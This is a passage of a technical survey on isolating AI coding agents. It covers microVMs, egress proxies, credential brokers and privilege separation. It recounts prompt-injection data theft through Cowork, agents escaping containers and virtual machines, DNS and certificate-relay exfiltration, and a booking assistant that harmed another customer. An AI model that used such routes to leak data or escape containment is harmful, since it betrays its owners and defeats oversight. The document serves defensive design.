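A microVM leaves out most emulated devices because each one adds code that an attacker can try to exploit. *Tracekit Box* (2026) runs agents in Firecracker microVMs because these start fast enough to give every job a new one. The host can also choose exactly which communication channels to offer. Prasakis notes that Amazon runs its customers' code in Firecracker too.

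Even a strong sandbox helps only if people use it. Prasakis surveyed 68 users of coding agents and found that 26 (38.2%) currently ran them in a sandbox, while 35 had never used one. Most of those 35 had never considered it. He recruited respondents through his own contacts, and a third of them worked in security, so the share of all users who run agents in a sandbox may well be lower. People who had tried sandboxes complained mostly about networking, repeated setup and moving files in and out.

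SideKernel, Prasakis's own microVM for Macs, is designed to remove these obstacles, at some risk. It automatically gives the agent access to the current folder, so the agent can destroy anything in it. It also makes any network port the agent opens available on the host's loopback address, where a hostile service could pass for one of the owner's. SideKernel and Docker Sandboxes each offered 19 of the 23 convenience features that Prasakis checked, compared with 12 for three other products. He was judging his own work, and the count does not measure security.

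### Anthropic's three products

Anthropic uses a different kind of sandbox for each of its three main agent products, depending on where the code runs and who is watching it. The chat service claude.ai runs code in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers and deletes the files after each session. This doesn't put the user's computer at risk, but it also means Claude can't work in the user's own folders. Anthropic still has to protect its own systems and isolate customers from one another.

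Claude Code works directly on a developer's machine and sandboxes commands with Seatbelt on macOS or bubblewrap on Linux. The sandbox lets commands read files and write inside the project folder, and blocks network access by default. It starts quickly and lets developers keep their usual tools. But a process outside the sandbox decides whether to sandbox each command, and a persuasive prompt injection or a tired user could cause it to run a command unsandboxed.

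Anthropic chose a full virtual machine for Claude Cowork's less technical users. The machine could access only two folders on the host: the one the user had chosen and a settings folder. Owners can make a folder read-only, or allow changes but not deletions. A link inside the folder can point to a file elsewhere, so the software must find where the link leads before checking whether the path is allowed.

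The virtual machine takes longer to start than the sandbox in Claude Code. It also hides the agent from the security software companies install on their computers, which can detect only one opaque process.

### Why the agent loop left the virtual machine

In Cowork's first version, the whole agent, including its loop, ran inside the virtual machine. No process outside could exempt a command from the sandbox, whereas Claude Code has a process that can. But if the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork couldn't respond at all, even to help the user find the problem.

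Anthropic therefore moved the agent loop to the host and left code execution in the virtual machine. The agent can now keep talking to the user if the virtual machine crashes. The model's commands run under the same file and network limits as before, so Anthropic considers the loss of security minimal.

That judgement is reasonable for hostile commands, but the loop also handles text from web pages and documents. Now that it runs on the host, a flaw in its code could give an attacker access to the host. The original design would have kept that attacker inside the virtual machine. Anthropic describes six main isolation mechanisms for that machine. Two of them operate outside its kernel and would still work even if the agent gained full control inside.

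### Airlock's second machine

A supervisor can enforce a policy only while the agent can't take over the supervisor. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi et al., 2026) puts the two in separate confidential virtual machines. The processor and its firmware protect each machine's memory from everything else on the computer, including the host's kernel and hypervisor. Cloud customers normally use confidential machines to keep their data from the cloud provider. Putting the agent and supervisor in the same one would protect both from the host, but it would not protect the supervisor from the agent.

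Airlock, published in November by researchers at Imperial College London and Microsoft, works as follows.

1. The firmware compares the starting software of both machines with expected fingerprints. It then gives them an area of shared memory that the host can't read, and stops the agent's machine from sharing memory with the host.
2. The agent's machine has no disk or network card of its own. It gets one file device and one socket device, a channel for exchanging data, and software in the supervisor's machine operates both.
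3. When the agent opens a file or a connection, the request travels through the shared memory to the supervisor's machine.
4. That machine checks the request against the owner's policy and performs it if allowed.

Abdollahi and colleagues built this on OpenShell and moved its supervisor into the second machine. Agents such as OpenClaw and Claude Code can run without changes.

The design assumes that an attacker may control the agent, every tool it uses and the kernel of its machine. The host may also be hostile and may work with the agent. Even then, the limits on files and network connections remain in force, and the agent can't read the credentials held by the supervisor, even if it finds another route to the network.

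All of this depends on the processor, its firmware and everything in the supervisor's machine, including a complete Linux kernel. The software in that machine must process requests from a hostile agent without error. Airlock also relies on the owner to write the right policy, and it can't detect whether a permitted action is harmful. It doesn't prevent an attacker from stopping the service, and it doesn't close every covert channel (a hidden way to pass information, such as through the timing of requests).

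### What Airlock costs

Abdollahi and colleagues compared Airlock with a setup that kept everything in one confidential machine.

| Operation | Result with Airlock |
|---|---|
| Round trip of a 64-byte message | 30.9 microseconds instead of 35.3 (12% faster) |
| Round trip of a 256 KB message | 374.5 microseconds instead of 171.8 (118% slower) |
| Bulk transfer through a socket | 51–70% lower throughput |
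| Ordinary reading and writing of files | At most 14% slower |
| Small writes that must reach the disk at once | 35% lower throughput and 2.5 times the delay |
| Local work in an average agent task | 20.7 seconds instead of 15.5 (33% more) |
| Average agent task from start to finish | 91.4 seconds instead of 85.7 (7% more) |

Socket throughput fell sharply, but the slowest transfer still ran at 4.1 gigabits per second, faster than most internet connections. The last two rows come from 12 tasks that OpenClaw performed six times in each setup with GPT-6.1 Sol. Waiting for the model took over 70% of the total time, which hid most of the local slowdown. A program that constantly saves small records to disk, such as a database, would slow down more than these tasks did.

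These figures are estimates, because no commercial processor yet had the Arm security features that Airlock needs. The researchers measured speed on a development board that imitates those features in software, and they expect real hardware to be faster. They used an emulator to check that the design works. They support their security claims by analysing the design, and report no trial in which a capable model tried to defeat it.

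### Is software isolation still enough?

Anthropic reported in May 2026 that the hypervisors, gVisor and seccomp in its products had all been dependable, but that parts it had written itself had failed. The most consequential failure was in its own network proxy. The company concludes that developers should prefer mature components, which years of attacks have tested, and be wary of custom ones.

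Abdollahi and colleagues argue that mature software is no longer enough against highly capable models. In 2026, agents escaped both containers and virtual machines, according to their paper and the OECD's *Claude Cowork AI Escapes Sandbox, Exposes Sensitive Mac Files* (2026). The OECD's record dates from July, after Anthropic's account, which therefore no longer fully describes even Anthropic's own products. TechRadar's *It's not just OpenAI models escaping and running riot* reports that Anthropic has since made Cowork run in the cloud by default, which moves the sandbox off the user's computer.

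OpenAI now also requires stronger isolation for code written by models, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). After a security incident involving its models, the company paused much of its own research that let models run code, and it says the new standards have caused "great cost and delays". It doesn't specify which kind of sandbox it considers strong enough.

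How well a virtual machine contains an agent seems to depend heavily on how much code it exposes to attack. Schneier on Security's *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (2026) quotes a tester who concluded that an off-the-shelf virtual machine exposes too much code to contain a model skilled at hacking. Even a virtual display adds some. But the same tester, quoted in a reader's comment, found that the model did not escape from Firecracker, though it might have with more time. One test can't establish that Firecracker is safe, but it suggests that virtual machines differ widely in how much protection they give.

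Both sides are partly right. Mature software probably has fewer undiscovered flaws than new software, but a capable model can search for the remaining ones much longer and more cheaply than a person can. Anthropic's warning about custom parts also applies to Airlock, which adds about 12,600 lines of new code to firmware, kernels and the supervisor's machine. If Anthropic is right, flaws are most likely in that code, and some could undo the hardware's protection.

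Most owners today can choose among kernel rules, containers, gVisor and microVMs. Kernel rules may be enough for a developer who mainly wants to prevent accidents. An agent that reads strangers' text, or runs strangers' code on a machine with valuable data, needs at least a microVM. Rivet's advice to use a fresh sandbox for each risky task also helps, because an intruder can't remain in the sandbox for the next task.

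### Files that the host later trusts

An agent can also affect the host without breaking its sandbox. In *The Week of Sandbox Escapes*, Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel (2026) describe how, during several months of research for the company Pillar Security, they found ways around the sandbox boundaries of Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Google's Antigravity. In almost every case, the agent only had to write something that a trusted program outside the sandbox would later run, load or treat as safe.

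The trusted program is a confused deputy because it acts with the owner's full authority on a file the agent wrote and has no record of who wrote it. Pillar therefore includes in an agent's blast radius everything the agent can write that the host later trusts, according to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*.

A stronger sandbox doesn't fix this fault. A folder shared with a virtual machine carries the agent's files to the host just as a folder shared with a container does. Even Airlock can only control which files the agent may change, not what another computer does with them afterwards.

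To prevent this, designers can give the sandbox read-only access to any files that host programs run automatically, including settings and startup files. Host programs can also treat any folder an agent has edited as untrusted and ask before running anything in it. Owners can build and test the agent's work in the sandbox instead of on the host.

A sandbox can also hold back the agent's changes until someone has checked them. Sandlock can store file changes separately, show them to the owner, then apply or discard them. *Tracekit Box* requires a decision on each changed file before returning it to the host. Both rely on the reviewer to spot harmful changes, which can look routine in a long build file. A fixed rule like FLOWSH's for startup files would leave fewer harmful changes for the reviewer to catch.

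### Is a local program an attacker?

Anthropic and the security company Armadin disagree about whether an attack on the sandbox from the host counts as a security issue. According to SiliconANGLE's *Armadin details full sandbox escape in Claude Cowork but Anthropic disputes risk* (2026), Armadin showed that a program already running on a Windows computer could take control of Cowork's virtual machine and remove its network limits. Armadin reported this on 20 March 2026. Anthropic replied four days later that it did not qualify as a security issue, because the attacker must already be able to run code on the host.

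The attack starts on the host and ends in the virtual machine, so a misled agent can't use it to reach the owner's files. Someone who can run programs under the owner's account can usually read those files already. Rivet makes the same distinction for agentOS. It trusts the program that sets up a sandbox and treats only the code inside as hostile, provided that each sandbox service has a single client.

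Armadin is concerned that the virtual machine gives an intruder a hidden place to work, because company security software may notice a strange program on the host but can't inspect what runs inside the virtual machine. According to SiliconANGLE, Cowork's service also relied on its callers to stay within their own sessions. Anthropic's advice to treat project settings like requests from the internet also covers services that listen on the local machine, which is hard to reconcile with trusting every local caller.

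Anthropic is right that the attack doesn't show an agent escaping, and it is less severe than the word "escape" suggests. But a boundary between sessions protects very little if each caller decides whether to respect it. The service could check which session a caller owns and refuse any request to loosen the limits. That would make the virtual machine less useful to an intruder, even one who can already run programs on the computer.

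## How can data leave a sandbox that works as designed?

A sandbox can keep an agent away from the host's files and still let it send out any data inside it, because most agents need a network connection. They download packages, call models and upload results, and any of those connections can also carry private data. Simon Willison calls the combination of private data, untrusted text and an outside channel the "lethal trifecta". Li and colleagues observe that agents have all three by default when nothing governs their network access. Egress control restricts the outside channel by limiting what may leave the sandbox over the network and where it may go.

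### A proxy that traffic cannot avoid

The usual design blocks all connections by default and sends traffic through a proxy that permits only listed destinations. The proxy has to run outside the sandbox, where the agent can't change it. Anthropic's Claude Code gives sandboxed commands only one route to the internet, a Unix socket connected to such a proxy. Vercel runs its customers' code in microVMs, and the host redirects all outgoing connections and name lookups through a firewall outside the microVM (Tuttle, 2026, *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox*). Configuring programs to use a proxy would not be enough, because hostile code can ignore the setting.

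The rules also have to cover every program, since shell commands bypassed the address checks in the fetch tools of Claude Code and Gemini CLI. Li and colleagues recommend checking the address when connecting, because a check on the name alone would be vulnerable to DNS rebinding.

Access to internal addresses is especially risky in the cloud, where a metadata service often gives credentials to any program on the machine that requests them. Strands Agents' *Strands Shell Security Model* describes a shell for agents that checks both the web address and the IP address it resolves to. By default, the shell blocks the metadata service, the loopback address and private networks.

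### The Cowork upload case

In January 2026, two days after Anthropic released Claude Cowork as a preview, the security company PromptArmor showed in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* that an attacker could use it to steal files. In the demonstration, a user gave Cowork a folder of confidential property documents, then added a file with hidden instructions that included a key to the attacker's Anthropic account.

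Cowork ran its code in a virtual machine that could reach very few sites. One of them was api.anthropic.com, the address of Anthropic's API, which Cowork needs to work. The agent followed the hidden instructions and used the attacker's API key to upload a loan document there. The proxy allowed the request because the destination was on its list. The attacker could then open the document, which contained partial Social Security numbers, from their own account.

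Cowork never required approval. The demonstration used Claude Haiku, a small model, but PromptArmor also got the stronger Claude Opus 4.5 to upload customer records in another scenario. The virtual machine had no flaw that a better hypervisor would have fixed.

Anthropic describes the case as a risk it missed. That may be true of its original design for the chat service, but according to PromptArmor, the researcher Johann Rehberger reported the same weakness in that service before Cowork existed, and Anthropic acknowledged it without fixing it.

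The fix adds another proxy, which intercepts traffic to Anthropic's interface. It lets through only requests that carry the token issued to that virtual machine for that session, so it rejects requests that use an attacker's key. It also blocks headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch something on the sender's behalf.

Anthropic put this proxy inside the virtual machine because its servers can't tell Cowork's requests apart from other customers' requests. But an agent that gained full control of the virtual machine might be able to bypass the proxy, whereas it couldn't reach a proxy on the host.

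Anthropic now treats each entry on the list of allowed sites as permission to use every function the site offers, although it had earlier thought of the list as a filter on destinations. Allowing access to api.anthropic.com had also allowed files to be uploaded to anyone's account there. The same applies to any site where strangers can have accounts, such as a code host or a file-sharing service. Docker's *Policies* warns that allowing github.com gives a sandbox access to everything on the site, including other users' material, and Anthropic warns that data can leave through github.com.

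### Filters that read only part of a connection

Most web traffic is encrypted with TLS. When a program opens a connection, it normally sends the site's name unencrypted, and many filters rely on this name. Tuttle explains that Vercel's firewall compares the name with the list, checks the IP address against any address rules, and passes ordinary traffic on without decrypting it.

Claude Code's proxy also relies on the hostname the program supplies. Anthropic warns that this makes domain fronting possible, in which the unencrypted hostname belongs to a permitted site but the encrypted request is for a different site on the same hosting network.

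The security start-up AIR found another gap of this kind in Vercel Sandbox. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) reports that code in the sandbox could present a specially made certificate, a file that proves identity, to an approved server. When that server checked the certificate, it contacted a second server that the attacker controlled and sent the data with the request. The firewall did not block this because the sandbox itself never connected to the attacker's server.

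AIR published the finding on 12 October 2026. Vercel had told AIR that it needed time and did not yet know how to fix the flaw. AIR had no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw, but could not rule this out.

Vercel already knew about this type of fault. In August, Tuttle had listed using trusted services as relays among the known ways around network limits. Techzine's *Vercel offers $1 million for hacking its AI sandbox* describes a two-week public challenge later that month, which also paid researchers for bypassing the network restrictions. AIR's announcement came six weeks after the challenge ended.

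A proxy that decrypts traffic can check much more, because it ends the program's encrypted connection, reads the request, and opens a new connection to the server. This would probably have stopped AIR's attack, because the program's certificate would have reached only the proxy. Vercel's firewall can work this way, but does so only for sites where the owner has set rules that require it.

| What the filter checks | What it can tell apart | What it misses | Cost |
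|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical address | Private and public networks | Different sites at one address | Addresses change, so lists go out of date |
| Site name at the start of the connection | One named site from another | The account, the function and the data sent | Little |
| Whole decrypted request | Reads from writes, and one account from another | Private data in a request that the rules allow | The proxy can read the traffic, and programs must accept its certificate |

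NVIDIA's *OpenShell* describes a supervisor that checks whole requests. For services the owner has configured, the supervisor can let an agent read through an interface but not write through it. Such a rule could have allowed Cowork's calls to the model and blocked file uploads, although Cowork might have needed uploads for its own work. Anthropic's check on the session token avoids that conflict.

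### Keeping secrets out of the sandbox

A leaked password or key does more lasting damage than most leaked files because the thief can use it from anywhere, even after the sandbox is gone. Environment variables are a poor place for keys, since other processes run by the same user can often read them. In the test by Li and colleagues described earlier, only the Codex CLI and Claude Code agents printed the secret. Gemini CLI's agent masked it every time, but its harness had not blocked the read, so the protection depended on the model's behaviour and another prompt could have removed it.

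A credential broker lets an agent use a secret without being able to read it. The broker is a program outside the sandbox, often the egress proxy.

1. The owner stores the secret on the host and states which service may receive it.
2. The agent sends a request without the secret, or with a placeholder in its place.
3. The broker decrypts the request and checks the destination. It may also check the path and the type of action.
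4. If the request passes, the broker adds the secret and sends the request to the service over a new encrypted connection.
5. If the service redirects the request to another address, the broker does not add the secret again.

The last rule matters because an attacker may be able to create a redirect from an approved site to their own server. If the broker added the secret to the redirected request, that server could read it. Strands Shell leaves the secret out even when the redirect leads back to the same host. This can break legitimate requests, but it removes the need to determine which redirects are safe.

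The agent can still use the secret through the broker, so the secret should grant as little access as possible. In Tuttle's example, code may submit results to one address but may not read anything else from the same service. A token that expires with the session also limits the damage if the broker leaks it.

### Two brokers that failed

Docker's sandboxes run coding agents in microVMs, and Docker states that raw credentials never enter the microVMs. A proxy on the host adds the credentials to outgoing requests. But a flaw in how the proxy handled kits, which are packaged agent configurations that often come from third parties, let an attacker obtain the credentials (CVE-2026-136998).

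When a developer approved a kit's request for a key, Docker recorded the service and the approved domains. According to The Hacker News' *Docker Sandboxes Flaw Lets Malicious AI Agent Kit Updates Steal Developers' API* (2026), the proxy later checked that an approval existed for the service but did not compare the destination with the recorded domains. A kit's author could therefore change the destination in an update, and the proxy would send the real key there without a new approval.

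Peyton Kennedy, who describes the discovery in Endor Labs' *CVE-2026-136998*, tested the flaw with a dummy key and his own server. The log recorded an allowed connection, but not that the proxy had added a key. The approval also remained in force after he deleted the sandbox. Docker fixed the flaw in version 0.55.0 on 30 November 2026, and no attacks were known.

Kennedy scored the severity at 6.9 out of 10 and Docker scored it at 5.6 on the same scale, partly because they disagreed about whether to count harm to the account that the key opens. That is the main harm to the account's owner. Docker shares stored keys among all sandboxes on a machine by default, and a developer's GitHub token usually allows changes to their code.

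A secret can also enter a sandbox in an incoming request. Daytona (2026), a company that hosts sandboxes, reported in April that requests to a sandbox had carried the caller's credential inside. A thief could have used it to reach the organisation's other sandboxes, and this would have looked like ordinary activity in the logs. Daytona fixed the fault within five hours by removing the credential at its proxy.

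### What can still get out

Data can leave through DNS lookups even if the sandbox blocks the connection that would normally follow. A program can hide data in the name it looks up, and the lookup eventually reaches a server run by the domain's owner. OSV's *CVE-2026-12039* (2026) reports that Docker's sandboxes applied their domain list to web traffic but forwarded lookups for any name. Docker fixed this in version 0.33.0. *Cracks in the Bedrock* (Hadad, 2026) demonstrates a similar channel in Amazon's AgentCore sandbox.

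Sending data out through DNS lookups is slow, which protects large files better than keys. If a program can send 100 bytes per lookup and makes one lookup per second, a file of 1 million bytes would take about 2.8 hours to send, but a 50-character key would need only one lookup. A firewall can prevent most of these leaks by answering lookups only for permitted domain names, as Vercel's does.

Restrictions can also lapse. Docker blocked ICMP, the protocol the `ping` command uses, when it created a sandbox's network. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-12539* (2026), Docker did not reapply the block when its background service restarted, so a sandbox that survived the restart could send ICMP traffic anywhere. Tests of egress rules therefore need to cover restarts as well as new sandboxes.

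An agent's answer can also carry data out. Li and colleagues mention image links, which a chat program may load automatically when it displays the answer. The request comes from the user's own computer, where the sandbox's proxy has no control over it, so the chat program has to refuse images from unapproved sites.

The hardest leak to block is a normal request to an approved service. Suppose an agent is allowed to comment on a public software project, and a prompt injection makes it include a private document in a comment. The request goes through because the site is on the approved list, the broker adds the owner's token, and commenting is permitted. The fix to Cowork would not stop this leak, since the request comes from the right account.

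To catch this, a system has to check the data as well as the destination. FLOWSH's labels, described earlier, could require approval because the agent had read a private document. Tuttle suggests sending selected requests through the owner's own proxy, which could remove sensitive fields. The proxy can recognise a known format, such as a card number, more easily than a paraphrase of a confidential plan. An owner who can't accept this risk has to keep the private data out of the sandbox or stop the agent from publishing.

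### What strict lists cost users

A short list of allowed domains blocks many harmless requests. According to Anthropic, Claude Code asks the user about each new domain by default. These prompts bring back some of the approval fatigue that its sandbox was meant to reduce. An administrator can make it refuse unlisted domains automatically, but the agent may then be unable to finish its task. For Docker's sandboxes, a University of Cambridge guide tells users to look up the blocked request in a log and add its domain to the list if the project needs it.

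Docker offers a "Balanced" list and a "Locked Down" policy. The balanced list allows model providers, package managers, code hosts and container registries, so most projects should work with little setup. But code hosts are the kind of broad site that Docker warns about. Under the locked-down policy, the user has to allow every destination by hand.

Changing the list during a task can reduce this conflict. In Tuttle's example, a sandbox can reach a package registry while trusted setup code installs what the project needs. The owner then removes that access before any generated code runs, briefly opens one destination for the result, and then blocks all traffic. This suits a job with predictable stages, but a coding agent that discovers a missing package halfway through would have to stop and ask for access to the registry again.

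## How should the system be divided so that one failure stays small?

If an agent's egress proxy and credential broker run in the same process as the agent, one flaw in that process can disable both. Older network services had the same weakness. Some developers removed it by splitting a service into a small part that holds the elevated privileges and a larger part that handles untrusted data.

### Privilege separation in OpenSSH

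OpenSSH lets people log in to remote computers. Throughout each connection, its server needs the rights of the superuser, the Unix account that can do anything on the machine. It uses them to sign messages with the machine's private key, open terminals and start programs under the user's account. The server used to process strangers' network traffic with the same rights, so a single bug could give an attacker control of the whole machine.

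Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003), in *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, describe a remedy called privilege separation. In OpenSSH it works as follows.

1. For each connection, a process with superuser rights, the monitor, starts a child process.
2. The child gives up its rights. It switches to an otherwise unused account and sees only an empty folder in place of the machine's files.
3. The child handles all the network traffic. When it needs a privileged operation, it asks the monitor.
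4. The monitor checks whether the request is valid at that stage of the login. For example, it checks a password only after it has checked the user name. If the child asks for anything else, the monitor ends the connection.
5. After a successful login, a new child takes over with the user's own rights and no others.

The child sends the monitor the data to sign and receives a signature, but never the private key. An agent uses a secret through a credential broker in much the same way.

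After the split, 67.7% of the server's code ran without special rights, including the parts of outside libraries that it used. Assuming that every line is equally likely to contain a bug, Provos and colleagues estimated that two thirds of new bugs would no longer give an attacker extra rights. They examined five known flaws that could have given an attacker superuser rights, and found that the new design limited the damage from all five. One was in a compression library, where no review of OpenSSH's own code would have found it. A login took 0.777 seconds after the split, up from 0.775.

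An attacker who controls the child can still attack the monitor by sending malformed requests to its interface. The attacker can also use the child to open network connections and waste the machine's resources. Even so, OpenSSH has since made privilege separation mandatory.

### The same division for an agent

Suppose Maya, a programmer, runs an agent on her workstation, and two colleagues also use the agent. She asks it to read a bug report in her mail, fix the bug, run the tests and upload the result to cloud storage. The team runs the language model on its own server. This system could be divided into seven services, each with its own process and its own account on the machine.

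| Service | What it may do | Who may call it |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Receive messages and pass them to the right user's agent loop | Users who have logged in |
| Control plane | Start the other services and set their policies, folders and secrets | The administrator, through a separate login; the gateway and supervisor, to fetch their own settings |
| Agent loop, one per user | Keep that user's agent memory and send requests to the supervisor | The gateway |
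| Supervisor, one per user | Check requests, perform the allowed ones and pass on calls to the model | That user's agent loop and subagents |
| Credential broker, one per user | Add the cloud key or mail password to approved requests | The supervisor |
| Tool worker | Run commands in the project folder, without network access | The supervisor |
| Subagent worker | Read mail from the bug tracker and write a report | The agent loop |

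The agent loop plays the role of OpenSSH's child process because it reads untrusted text, and the supervisor plays the role of the monitor. The loop can't call the control plane, so a misled model can't loosen its own limits. The subagent worker has narrower rights than the loop that starts it.

Every OpenSSH login follows the same few steps, so the monitor can refuse any request that comes out of order. But an agent chooses its steps as it works, so its supervisor has to allow more requests in any order, which gives an attacker more of them to misuse.

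Government guidance supports this kind of division. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026) recommends separate agents for separate functions, strict boundaries where one agent hands work to another, and segmentation to limit how far damage can spread. It also recommends that agents authenticate every call to each other and to other services, and that they never be able to change their own privileges. The US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) released the guidance on 1 May with the US National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

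In one scenario from the guidance, an attacker takes over a customer-support agent's scheduling component, which comes from another company. The agent still relies on permission decisions made when it started, so the attacker can use the agent's account-management functions, then move on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. In Maya's system, the supervisor would check each request as it arrived, and a tool worker would have no connection to any other worker.

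The agencies also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks and never to give them broad access. But a low-risk task can still harm someone else. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) discussed a news report about an assistant for booking gym classes that removed another customer from a waiting list to get its user a place, and could not undo the change.

### OpenShell's four parts

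NVIDIA's OpenShell is a working system with a similar division. NVIDIA's *Architecture* describes the design as it stood in late 2026.

| Part | What it does | Credentials it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Manages sandboxes, stores policies and decides who may do what | The key that signs tokens for the other parts |
| Supervisor | Checks requests, adds service credentials and opens approved connections | Service credentials, and tokens that normally work for one run of one sandbox |
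| Sandbox | Runs the agent and reports its network requests | A public key that can check the supervisor's token but can't create one |
| Compute driver | Creates the sandbox and supervisor, connects them and blocks the sandbox's other network routes | The supervisor's first credentials, which it delivers |

In OpenShell, the gateway fills the roles of both the gateway and the control plane in Maya's system, and the supervisor also acts as the credential broker. Inside the sandbox, a small unprivileged process runs the agent as its child. Abdollahi and colleagues call this process the broker, although it handles no credentials. It intercepts the agent's network calls, but the supervisor makes every decision.

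If Maya's agent ran in OpenShell, its upload would travel as follows.

1. The upload program tries to connect to the storage service. The kernel pauses the call and notifies the broker.
2. The broker identifies the program from the kernel's records, not from the name the program gives itself.
3. The broker sends the request to the supervisor over their private channel, the only network route out of the sandbox.
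4. The supervisor looks for a rule that allows this program to reach this destination. If it finds one, it replaces a placeholder in the request with the real cloud key.
5. The supervisor opens the connection to the storage service and relays the data.

The agent can't start until the supervisor has confirmed that the boundary is in place. If the supervisor disconnects, the sandbox freezes the agent, and the agent is terminated if the connection doesn't recover in time. An attacker who took over the broker could lie about which program was making a request, but would still be limited by the supervisor's list of destinations.

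In the May 2026 design, the supervisor still ran inside every sandbox and started the agent as a restricted child process, according to NVIDIA's *How OpenShell Works*. In July, the software company Red Hat (2026) pointed out that the supervisor therefore shared a kernel with the agent, so an attack on the kernel could corrupt the supervisor and the limits it enforced.

The new design only partly solves this problem. With Docker or Podman, the supervisor has its own container but still shares the host's kernel with the agent. With OpenShell's virtual machine driver, the agent has a separate kernel and the supervisor runs on the host. Airlock also protects the supervisor from the host.

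Owners also need to check OpenShell's defaults. NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance* explains that the supervisor blocks every destination the policy doesn't list. But if Maya added a rule that allowed uploads and forbade deletions, OpenShell would log deletions and let them through until she switched the rule from auditing to enforcement. NVIDIA recommends auditing first so that a wrong rule doesn't break the agent's work, but an owner can easily forget to switch to enforcement afterward.

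An agent can propose changes to its own network rules. The gateway then runs a policy prover, which uses formal logic to work out what a change would allow. If the prover finds risky new access, such as a new host that would receive credentials, a person must review the change. According to NVIDIA, the prover can also show the reviewer a specific action that would exceed the owner's limits.

### Most parts in one process

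Many agent systems run most of their parts without isolation between them. *AgentKernel*, a September 2026 paper, describes how AIOS offers its services through an HTTP server but can run agents inside the server's Python process. Those agents share the server's memory, so they can bypass the interface that is supposed to control them. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit also runs its policy engine in the same process as the agents, and its documentation describes this as "application-level governance, not OS kernel-level isolation".

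OpenFang is stricter and checks quotas and permissions for every message to an agent it hosts. *AgentKernel* rates OpenFang's security features as the richest of the four agent runtimes it compares. However, the HTTP server, the permission checks and the agents' loops all run in one process. OpenFang is written in Rust, which prevents many of the memory errors that let attackers take over a process. If an attacker got in another way, there would be no process boundary between the server and the agents.

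A single process is easier to install, and its parts can call each other without passwords or network delays. It may be a reasonable choice for one user whose agent has access to little of value.

*AgentKernel* proposes a division that also takes account of where the agent's inputs came from. It labels each input with a trust level, from fully trusted system text down to untrusted content, and the labels follow the information into memory. When a tool is about to run, the system computes its permissions:

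*S* = *S*(developer) ∩ *S*(operator) ∩ *S*(context)

The developer and the operator each set a limit in advance. A third limit depends on the current task and the labels on the information that led to it. The system combines these limits into a list of allowed files and addresses, which the kernel enforces on the tool and every process it starts. Maya's agent might therefore be allowed to upload a file when she requests it but not when the bug report prompted the upload.

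*AgentKernel* labels each memory separately rather than giving the whole session one label. With a single label, a session that included one private email and one untrusted web page would have everything in it treated as both secret and untrusted, which would make the agent much less useful. However, an attacker may write text that makes two sources hard to tell apart, so that a memory derived from it is labelled as more trustworthy than it should be.

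The design depends on the agent having no other route to models, tools or storage. *AgentKernel* states that this can hold even when its software runs as a library inside the agent's process. Yet it criticises another runtime, SmythOS, because code in the same process can bypass that runtime's checks. The same criticism seems to apply to an embedded *AgentKernel* if the process runs any attacker-controlled code. The paper bases its security argument on an analysis of the design and leaves formal proofs for later work.

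### Counting what an attacker can reach

Maya's system shows how much division can help. It has eight assets to protect: the project folder, the rest of her home folder, her SSH keys for logging in to other machines, the cloud key, her mail, her browser session (the stored data that keeps her logged in to websites), the agent's memory and her colleagues' sessions.

Suppose an attacker can run their own code in one of the seven parts, while the others keep working correctly. The diagram shows what each part can use, directly or by calling another part.

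```
control plane      → every other part, and any folder on the machine
gateway            → agent loop, other users' sessions
agent loop         → supervisor, subagent worker, agent memory
supervisor         → tool worker, credential broker, agent memory
subagent worker    → supervisor (mail requests only)
credential broker  → cloud key, mail
tool worker        → project folder
```

The supervisor can reach the agent's memory because it passes on the loop's calls to the model, and those calls contain memories. The counts below include every asset that can be reached by following the arrows, even if the attacker can use it only within limits. For example, a captured agent loop can't read the cloud key, but it can request uploads that use the key.

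| Compromised part | Single process | Divided system | Assets within reach in the divided system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control plane | 8 | 8 | All |
| Gateway | 8 | 5 | Project, cloud key, mail, agent memory, other users' sessions |
| Agent loop | 8 | 4 | Project, cloud key, mail, agent memory |
| Supervisor | 8 | 4 | Project, cloud key, mail, agent memory |
| Credential broker | 8 | 2 | Cloud key, mail |
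| Tool worker | 8 | 1 | Project |
| Subagent worker | 8 | 1 | Mail |
| Total | 56 | 25 | |

In the single process, every part runs under Maya's account and shares the same memory, so capturing any part exposes all eight assets. Dividing the system cuts the total from 56 to 25. Only the control plane can then reach the home folder, the SSH keys and the browser session, because Maya's task needs none of them.

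The totals unrealistically treat all parts as equally likely to fail and all assets as equally valuable. An attack is more likely to begin in the tool worker than in the control plane, because the tool worker runs code that strangers may have written. The number of assets the tool worker can reach falls from 8 to 1. The control plane can still reach every asset, so it needs the least contact with outside text and the most careful review.

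### One shared token

Now suppose that, to save time, the developer gave all seven services the same administrator token for calling one another, and the control plane accepts it too. An attacker who has compromised the tool worker can read the token from the worker's settings, log in to the control plane and give the worker access to any folder. Every count returns to 8 and the total to 56, although the services still run in separate processes.

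A second restriction would reduce the damage. If the control plane accepted connections only from the gateway, the supervisor and the administrator, the stolen token would be useless from the other four services. The counts for the gateway and the supervisor would rise to 8, the other counts would stay the same, and the total would be 32.

Joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warns that attackers can steal keys and tokens when organisations share them among several agents, never change them or protect them poorly. NVIDIA similarly warns that placing a user's certificate inside an OpenShell sandbox would remove the boundary between the user and the agent, since the agent could then identify itself to the gateway as that user.

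### When layers multiply

The shared token also shows why several layers can be much weaker than they look. Suppose three checks each miss 5% of attacks. If their misses are independent, an attack gets past all three with probability:

0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125, or about 0.01%

But suppose a single fault, such as a stolen token, disables all three checks 1% of the time. The probability is then:

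0.01 + 0.99 × 0.000125 ≈ 0.0101, or about 1%

The shared fault makes a successful attack about 80 times as likely. Adding a fourth check of the same quality would barely help, because the chance of a successful attack would still be about 1%. Halving the chance of the shared fault would roughly halve the risk.

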